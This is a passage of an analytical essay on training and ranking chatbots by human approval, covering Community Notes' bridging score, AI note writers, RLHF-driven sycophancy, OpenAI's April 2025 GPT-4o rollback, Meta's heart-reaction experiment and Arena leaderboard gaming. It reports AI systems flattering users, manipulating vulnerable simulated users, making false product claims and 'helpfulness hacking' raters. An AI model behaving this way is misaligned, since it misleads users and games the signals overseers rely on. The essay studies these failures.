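Some disagreements don't need separate models. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether chatbot replies were acceptable. For each of 107 prompts, three of the participants judged three replies. A majority accepted at least two of the replies for 79% of the prompts, so a label naming only the best reply would hide that another was acceptable.

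That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more acceptable replies, so the result can't show whether people's cultural backgrounds explain what they accepted. One of the paper's examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Some people may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed, but a single answer can resolve this by explaining both dates.

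When a disagreement can't be settled by giving both views, personalization means giving up a common standard. If each user's approval defines a good answer for that user, a false claim that pleases its reader counts as correct. Personalization also leaves out people who are harmed by an answer but don't use the chatbot, like the tenants who receive eviction notices. When everyone gets a different answer, users also have a harder time noticing mistakes by comparing answers.

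Gârbacea accepts that personalization could trap people in filter bubbles, entrench their current values and make them easier to manipulate, and proposes personalizing within limits, with the same safety rules for everyone. That works well for tone and level of detail, where one person's choice hardly affects anyone else. But people also disagree about where the limits should be, and the developer can't personalize the limits while keeping the same rules for everyone.

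## Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

When everyone will see the same answer, a developer can look for one that opposing groups both accept. The largest working example is Community Notes, which lets users of X add short corrections or missing context to misleading posts. X, then called Twitter, began testing it in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's *Introduction* to the programme explains that a note appears under a post only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it helps, so a majority alone is not enough. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the same principle for Meta's platforms.

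### How the score works

The designers, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that person u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The general level of ratings is μ, the rater's leniency is i_u, and the note's helpfulness is i_n. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. It is the product of their positions on a line with zero in the middle, so it is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software fits all these numbers to the ratings together, without any information about people's politics, so people who rate the same notes alike end up close to each other on the line.

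X uses only i_n to decide a note's status. It shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40, marks it "not helpful" if i_n is −0.08 or below, and otherwise labels it "needs more ratings".

Suppose the general level is 0.2 and all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0) but split into two camps, at +1 and −1. A partisan note gets 90 approvals, all from one camp, and a shared note gets 70, half from each camp.

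| | Approvals in camp +1 | Approvals in camp −1 | Total | Helpfulness, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 of 100 | 0.3 |
| Shared note | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 of 100 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the prediction must be 1 in one camp and 0 in the other:

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

This gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5, so X withholds the partisan note. The shared note has the same approval rate in both camps, so f_n is 0, i_n is 0.5, and X shows it. The pilot's original rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have shown the partisan note and withheld the shared one. A thousand more approvals from camp +1 wouldn't help the partisan note, because its viewpoint already explains them.

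In this simplified version, the score depends on the average of the two camps' approval rates, however many raters each camp has. This is close to post-stratification with each camp weighted equally, except that the groups come from rating histories instead of a census. Neither camp has a veto, so a note that 100% of one camp and 20% of the other approved would score 0.4 and just pass. The deployed system has further filters, including a limit on how partisan a note can be.

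The fitting procedure also penalises large values of i_n, five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty now works as if about nine neutral raters had already given every note zero helpfulness. If the real raters come equally from both camps, the score after k ratings is roughly

i_n × k / (k + 9)

A note that everyone likes (i_n = 0.8 in the example) therefore needs 9 ratings to reach 0.40, while the shared note needs 36. The penalty protects against a few lucky or coordinated votes, but it also holds back good notes. Of 529,847 waiting notes that had passed the main scoring model's other tests, 33.7% would also pass the penalized test if they received more ratings of the same quality.

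### Accuracy, speed and reach

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used a framework based on language models to assess health notes that raters had found helpful. The framework judged that 11.7% failed on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. After two experts reviewed 89 of the notes that failed on correctness, the researchers concluded that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. The two studies used different notes and different judges, so their results don't show that accuracy has fallen.

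*Fact-check?* (2026) is a broader test, covering 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok to check. Notes were displayed on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. On these figures, a displayed note multiplies the odds that Grok finds a post inaccurate by about 4.4, so agreement between camps is useful evidence against the post. The absence of a note lowers those odds by only about 5%, so a lack of agreement is almost no evidence that the post is accurate. Grok can be wrong, however, and 37.4% of the notes on posts it judged accurate added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim.

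Notes change what readers believe. In an April 2022 survey, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a high-scoring note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw the post alone. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier survey had put the reduction at 41% for high-scoring notes and 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule, but the researchers had used that survey to pick the best of several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. Agreement among raters carried over only partly to readers. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

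Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found in 2024 that people trusted notes written for a specific post more than generic misinformation labels. This supports explaining a correction, but it doesn't isolate the voting rule's effect on trust.

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note, but a note can't undo earlier reposts. In *The Making of Community Notes* (2024), an interviewer pointed to research suggesting that half of a post's views come within 79 minutes. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues replied that viral posts, which attract most of the notes, stay in wide circulation for up to 24 hours. They said that notes took a median of about five hours to appear in the first days of the Israel–Hamas conflict, while some professional fact-checks of the same claims took two to four days.

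Most notes never appear. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings each and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Many of the unpublished notes were presumably bad, so these figures don't measure how much good material X withholds. In small languages, the main obstacle is a shortage of raters. X published only 7.76% of Greek notes, which had a median of 19 ratings compared with 37 overall, but the share rose to 11.68% after adjusting for the number of ratings.

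### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that propose notes, but people still do all the rating. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran such a program for three months. It searched the web and X, skipped 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead, and published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

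X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. But AI writers can respond only after enough users have flagged a post, so their notes often arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Individual ratings favoured the AI notes, which scored about 0.10 higher than human notes on the 0-to-1 scale among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, they rated the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, the human note higher 13.2% of the time, and the two equally in the remaining cases.

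Raters credited the AI's notes with better sources and less biased language than human notes. But they were more likely to object that the AI's notes weren't needed (36.6% of critical ratings, compared with 25.7% for human notes), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

AI-written notes have since become a large part of the programme. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86% in a year. In June 2026, their own Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of raters' votes. When another writer also proposed a note on the same post, Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

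The team describes this output as an addition to human work, but judging by the team's figures, it seems to have replaced some human work too. If the 52% share also held in September 2026, people wrote at most 48% of a total that had grown to 1.86 times its earlier level, or at most about 89% of what they wrote before AI writers arrived.

### Training a model on the ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) first proposed using these ratings to train a model to write notes, which they called "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how various kinds of people would rate a draft note. Software would combine those predictions into an expected i_n, and training would make high-scoring drafts more likely. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, extra approval from a camp that already likes the note would add very little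 to the reward. Tong and colleagues also trained on a community's judgement, using citations, but they counted every citation equally.

The researchers who made the proposal, several of whom worked on Community Notes, warned that a model could learn to write persuasive notes that score well but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, produce more notes than people can rate, or discourage human writers. They suggested also rewarding new styles and approaches so that the model wouldn't just repeat what had worked.

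X has since built a system along these lines. One of the Community Writer's two drafting models is CN Grok, a version of Grok with extra training on what people had found helpful. Another customised Grok model predicts whether raters will approve a draft and rejects weak drafts. After a note is published, a simpler model checks its incoming votes every minute, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes the note if it is unlikely to succeed.

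The Community Writer's results show that such a system can win approval at scale from people who usually disagree. It is unclear how much of this comes from CN Grok's training, since Miller and colleagues say their comparison of writing techniques is limited. They measure success by approval, speed and the number of votes used. These measures would not detect helpfulness hacking, because a persuasive false note would count as a success.

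### Does agreement across camps indicate truth?

The best argument for the rule is that political bias pushes the two camps in opposite directions. A false note that flatters one camp will usually annoy the other, so it gets a middling score however many supporters rate it. Jay Baxter, who led the early work on the algorithm, says that people who have disagreed substantially tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. Baxter adds that the rule almost works better on polarised topics, because on uncontroversial ones people will approve a note with weaker writing or sources.

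This protects against errors that differ between the camps, but not against errors they share. Suppose a note falsely says that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% of each camp approves it. Its i_n is 0.6, the same as a true note with those votes would get. Anyone can look up a state capital, but it would be harder to correct a false belief about a foreign enemy that left and right both hold during a war.

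Notes usually cite sources, so raters can check those sources instead of relying only on their own beliefs. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that at least 5% of English notes linked to fact-checking organisations. The share was 7% among notes rated "helpful" and 1% among those rated "not helpful". The crowd's accuracy therefore depends partly on professional fact-checkers.

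The rule also hides some true statements. If 90% of one camp and 20% of the other approve an accurate correction, its i_n is 0.35 and it stays hidden. Columbia Journalism Review criticises such programmes for failing to deal with misinformation on divisive topics, where the two sides often never agree. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, replies that there may be little point in showing a correct note that won't inform people, and that a note which seems unfair could reduce trust in all the others. Baxter suggests that someone could perhaps write a better note. These are reasonable answers if the aim is to persuade a divided audience, but they imply that the score measures something other than truth, and a reader who would have learned from the hidden note doesn't see it.

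The algorithm is also limited to balancing the divisions it detects. X's model places everyone on a single line, running roughly from left to right. Wojcik and colleagues chose one dimension because a second added little with the small dataset they had in 2022. Using 212.9 million ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Adding it reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third barely helped.

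Among frequently rated notes that hardly split left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along this second division, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second dimension to the model wouldn't be enough to publish the more divisive notes, because their helpfulness scores stay low with or without it. X would have to decide whether a note should bridge both divisions, which is stricter than the current rule, or just one, which is more lenient. Even a model with many dimensions would miss a division between the raters and people who never rate notes.

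Some of the agreement may also come from the rules about whose ratings count. In the 2022 version, X ignored people whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. Together with a filter on note authors, this removed about half of all ratings. Like CrowdTruth's filter on workers, the rater filter can exclude careful dissenters along with careless raters. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 study in which Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that such systems push minority raters towards the majority's view, and that X should instead weight people by how reliable they have proved to be.

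The designers also defend the system on grounds that don't depend on the notes being true. They say that X has no button for promoting or demoting a single note, and that they would rather take the whole system down than overrule one result. Anyone can download the code and the ratings and check the outcome. This arrangement comes closer to Coyne's authority role than ordinary annotation does, although the raters are volunteers, not a representative group.

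Hiding a note does limited harm on X, because the post just stays as it was. The consequences are greater when decisions about which notes to show become training data. The Community Writer's filters learn to predict which notes will win approval, so an accurate note that the opposing camps disagreed about counts as a failure, just like a false one. X also lets AI writers publish up to 50 notes a day if their net success rate is 10%, and up to 500 if it is 20%. A writer can raise that rate by being more accurate, or by choosing less divisive topics, such as scams instead of Gaza.

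## What models learn when user approval is the target

A chatbot trained on user feedback can win approval without becoming more accurate, as can the AI programs that write Community Notes. The risk is greater for the chatbot because users rate replies to their own questions, and those replies don't need approval from people with opposing views.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about three models. None of them has 8K, but the chatbot says that two do. The shopper buys one of those two and clicks thumbs-up, but would click thumbs-down after using it for a week.

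The first click recorded the shopper's immediate approval, not their later approval or what was good for them. Later approval is usually a better guide, but only if the person discovers the mistake. Someone who takes a useless supplement for a cold on a chatbot's advice will recover anyway, and may be grateful for the advice for years. Flattery can also go uncorrected, because people tend to trust a flattering chatbot more, as Myra Cheng and colleagues found in a 2026 study in *Science*.

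Immediate approval is also inconsistent, as PRISM's scores for "Hello" showed. Averaging over many users removes most of the random variation, but it doesn't remove a tendency that most users share, such as enjoying being told they are right.

### Why training widens a small gap

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's replies contain an impressive false claim that raters don't notice, and that raters score these replies above all the honest ones. A reply picked at random is misleading 5% of the time. If the chatbot writes ten replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, the result is misleading 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 50 replies, it is misleading 92% of the time. The rate rises because a larger set of replies is more likely to include one that fools the raters, even though the raters are no easier to fool than before.

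RLHF has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring replies more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before training, the chatbot agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If people prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, its reward is higher by log 1.5, or 0.41. Idealised training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41/τ), where τ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour. The rate of agreement rises to 27% with τ = 1 and 65% with τ = 0.2. With τ = 0.1 it reaches 94%, so a mild preference among raters leads the chatbot to agree nearly every time.

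The same process can reduce sycophancy. If people preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with τ = 0.1 would cut agreement with the false belief from 20% to 0.4%. If the chatbot never agreed with it before training, training would have no agreeing replies to make more common.

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer to each, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher more often than not, but the model writing the replies had been instructed to agree or disagree, which may have made the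 errors easier to spot than in ordinary conversation.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question rates the replies, because someone with a misconception will tend to favour a reply that shares it. They don't test this, but almost all user feedback comes from the person who asked the question.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20%, and they prove that the smallest penalty that achieves this changes the rest of the training result as little as possible. But the penalty requires software that can detect when a user's belief is false, and developers rely on user approval partly because they lack such software.

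### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This early assessment covers several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the clicks contributed.

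Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and didn't name sycophancy. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

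The user test could hardly have settled the matter, because it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A few days later it also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give hands-on testing more influence, let volunteers try some models early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

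That August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a more direct remedy, in which the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. These are large improvements, though they depend on OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy. OpenAI also still uses user preferences in training, since the software that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question is trained partly on how often people prefer its responses.

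OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%.

### How relative weights decide the outcome

OpenAI's claim that harmless changes can be harmful together follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The total reward is

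total = main weight × main score + approval weight × approval score

With a main weight of 1, the flattering reply scores 0.3 lower before approval is counted and gains 0.5 for each unit of approval weight, so it scores higher overall once the approval weight exceeds 0.6. If the main weight falls to 0.8, this threshold falls to 0.48. The last column of the table gives the share of flattering replies after idealised training with τ = 0.1, assuming the chatbot originally wrote both replies equally often.

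| Main weight | Approval weight | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 88% |

In the second and third settings, the honest reply still scores higher. The flattering reply scores higher when the larger approval weight is combined with the smaller main weight. But this threshold matters less than it seems to, because raising the approval weight from 0 to 0.5 makes flattery about eight times as common, even though the flattering reply never scores higher in that range.

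Weights also mean little unless the reader knows the scale of each signal. If the developer recorded approval from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.06 would reach the first threshold.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues ran the most direct experiment with real users. They tested three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

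| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 280 more per million replies. That increase came with a 16% drop in the score from a separate reward model for helpfulness. The smaller gain in hearts is imprecise, with a margin of error from just under 1% to about 19%.

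The farewells show that a signal can be informative before training and misleading afterwards. People often leave a heart at the end of a good conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The goodbye was a sign that the conversation had gone well, not the reason it had. Training rewarded the goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

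Replies also became visibly more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

A warmer tone may itself make replies less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11.0 points when the user stated a false belief. The experiment did not train models for approval, but Han and colleagues' results suggest that doing so can produce warmth.

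### Do people's preferences cause sycophancy?

Ethan Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models tended to repeat users' stated political and philosophical views. The next year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to target them and treated the others properly, behaviour that would barely affect an average over all users.

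*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three families of open models was present before preference training, which many researchers had concluded was its main source. The study compared versions that developers had published from each stage of training, measuring how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's opinions, or gave needlessly flattering personal advice. After learning only from general text and example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

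Training with checkable rewards didn't always make models less likely to agree with users either. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a further stage that included such rewards.

These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that training amplifies existing behaviour. They have limited bearing on the GPT-4o update because the models were small and much of their preference data came from other language models instead of users' clicks.

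In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined people's choices directly, using a language model to grade how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user was right. In votes from Chatbot Arena (LMArena's original name), people preferred the more agreeable reply 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two replies were equally agreeable. When the replies differed, the more agreeable one therefore won about 59% of the votes, close to the 60% in the earlier example.

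Much of that preference was reasonable, because users often made valid claims. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in Arena votes grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. It was 3.4 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to study diverse values. The replies in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable reply may also have won for other reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that visitors to a voting site may pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may have thought more about values. This fits Coyne's concern about vague instructions.

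Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on scores from a judge that either emphasised or suppressed values likely to make it reward agreement, such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge emphasised these values. Placing a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models without any further training.

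### Asking again after the consequences

When people rate advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent the second with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which simulates what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating.

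They tested the method in simulated shops like the one in the television example. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper couldn't. The shopper's true benefit was −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the shopper, predicted the outcomes and gave the ratings. With immediate ratings, the shopper's satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero.

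The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People using the first chatbot would have been better off on average buying nothing, yet they initially rated it as highly as the second. A company couldn't have used thumbs-up ratings from the end of the chat to decide which chatbot to keep.

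This is strong evidence that immediate approval can mislead, but weaker evidence that simulation will work elsewhere. The chatbots were small, older models, the judges in training were simulated, and the researchers gave participants their requirements. People can also easily find out whether a television has 8K after they buy it. It would be much harder to simulate the next ten years for someone who asks whether to leave their job.

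Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because it isn't given the chatbot's reply and so can't be persuaded by it. This prevents persuasion, but training can still exploit a consistent error in the simulator. If the simulator always overrates one brand, the chatbot will learn to recommend that brand.

A company could instead wait and ask real users how things turned out. This takes longer, and it wouldn't work with feedback like Anthropic's, which doesn't include a user ID.

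### Voting sites that rank chatbots

LMArena (now Arena) ranks chatbots by immediate approval alone. Blind voting prevents brand names from influencing visitors, but style still affects their votes. In August 2024 the site's operators reported that longer replies won more votes, and that lists, headers and bold text helped a little. They began to publish a ranking that adds a term for style, γ × d, to the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, where d measures how much longer or more heavily formatted one reply is than the other, and γ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. A model gets less credit for a win that the length of its reply alone would predict. The adjustment treats padding and useful detail alike, and it doesn't correct for confident false claims.

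Surge AI, which supplies human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning reply included a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Random votes would also have differed from Surge's judgments about half the time, so if those votes were typical, voting barely reflects Surge's idea of quality. But Surge has a commercial interest in the view that free votes are poor data, and some of the disagreements may have been matters of taste.

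Surge's main example is a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the site. When someone asked it the time, it produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering. That version ranked second in April 2025, and the one Meta released to the public ranked about 30 places lower.

Chatbot Arena let companies test several variants of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

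Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Arena replied that it estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote. New votes do correct for luck, but new visitors have much the same tastes as the earlier ones, so if a company picks the variant whose style voters overrate most, its score will stay too high.

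The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response ignored the paper's most interesting point, that companies could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena instead said that any company could test multiple variants, within the site's capacity. It promised to label retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

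Arena was right to challenge some of the other criticisms. It objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data and put the share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because they use different definitions of "open". In the published paper, fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights for another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

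The two sides also disagreed about the value of the votes as training data. Singh and colleagues found that a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test was 23.5% with no Arena data in its training mix and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react. The result does suggest that access to Arena's data is valuable, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of that data.

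### What users notice that tests miss

User feedback also helped end the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI's evaluations had missed the problem, which became clear only after two days of wide use, while the company was monitoring feedback and other signals. Users can find faults that nobody thought to test for, because they ask questions that no test includes and notice patterns that build up over many conversations.

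In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company then checked the model's verbal habits and found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. Engineers later traced this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The reward applied only to that personality, yet the habit spread to replies without it, perhaps partly because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training examples. The users' complaints prompted the check, but they didn't identify the cause or, as far as OpenAI reports, mention goblins.

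Using feedback to flag problems avoids much of the danger of using it as a reward. People investigate the complaints and decide what to fix, and the chatbot isn't rewarded for replies that merely discourage complaints.

Feedback can also help compare finished models. Han and colleagues' predicted heart rates correlated at 0.95 with the actual rates across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts. New users who gave more hearts were also somewhat more likely to be active a week later, though people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. Han and colleagues propose using the predictions, alongside checks of safety and factual accuracy, to stop releases that users would like less. This is safer than training on hearts, provided that the company compares only a few versions. If it built 50 and released the one with the most predicted hearts, it would be selecting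 for whatever earns hearts, including unnecessary goodbyes.

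## Why training on popular opinion weakens trust in a model

People who rate a flattering chatbot more highly may also come to trust it more, but flattery is no reason to trust it. Trust is an attitude, which a company can measure with a survey, but whether a chatbot deserves trust depends on how it arrives at its answers. The philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023) hold that it is rational to trust someone or something with a task only if they are trustworthy at that task. People can trust too much or too little, as *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out. For example, a doctor may rely on an untrustworthy diagnostic system or ignore a trustworthy one.

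Training on popular opinion can therefore raise people's trust in a model while weakening their grounds for it. The argument that it weakens those grounds has four steps:

1. An answer to a factual question deserves trust only if it would tend to be different were the facts different.
2. A model trained on popular opinion gives the popular answer, even where popular opinion is wrong.
3. Users can't see where popular opinion is wrong.
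4. So on those questions, users have no good grounds for relying on the model.

### Testing the premises

The first premise can be put in terms of probability. Suppose a chatbot says that a cold remedy works. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds that the remedy works by

P(chatbot says it works, if it does) / P(chatbot says it works, if it doesn't)

If a chatbot endorses 90% of the remedies that work and 30% of those that don't, its endorsement should triple a user's estimate of the odds that a remedy works. If it endorses 90% of both, its endorsement should leave that estimate unchanged, so it is worthless as evidence even when it is correct.

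The premise gives odd results when applied to a single answer. Seven times eight is always 56, so even a lucky guess of 56 could never have been wrong. It is more sensible to check whether the answers to many questions of the same kind change when the facts do.

The second premise is too strong. Raters sometimes look things up, and developers train on other signals too. In Shapira and colleagues' test, public reward models scored corrections above agreement with a false belief on most prompts. Models also keep knowledge that most people lack. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that 93% of 2,414 Americans held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Arguing for the economists' view, GPT-4.1 persuaded 34.4% of people who got no warning about the model to reverse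 their position. But the researchers had told it which side to take, so this doesn't show what it would have said to someone who simply asked.

A model probably becomes more likely to repeat a popular error as training gives more weight to opinion and other signals cover the question less well.

The third premise is mostly right, because the wording of an answer often gives no clue to whether it is correct. *The Polite Liar* (2025) imagines a model that is right on 70% of trivia questions and phrases every answer as a flat statement. Even if its internal estimates of its own accuracy are perfect, users see only the wording. Popular errors are also unusually hard to catch, because the easiest check is to ask someone else, who probably shares the belief. Some users do know the subject or follow a link to a source, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that relying on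 an answer is justified only if users can, in practice, inspect and contest its basis.

### Four objections

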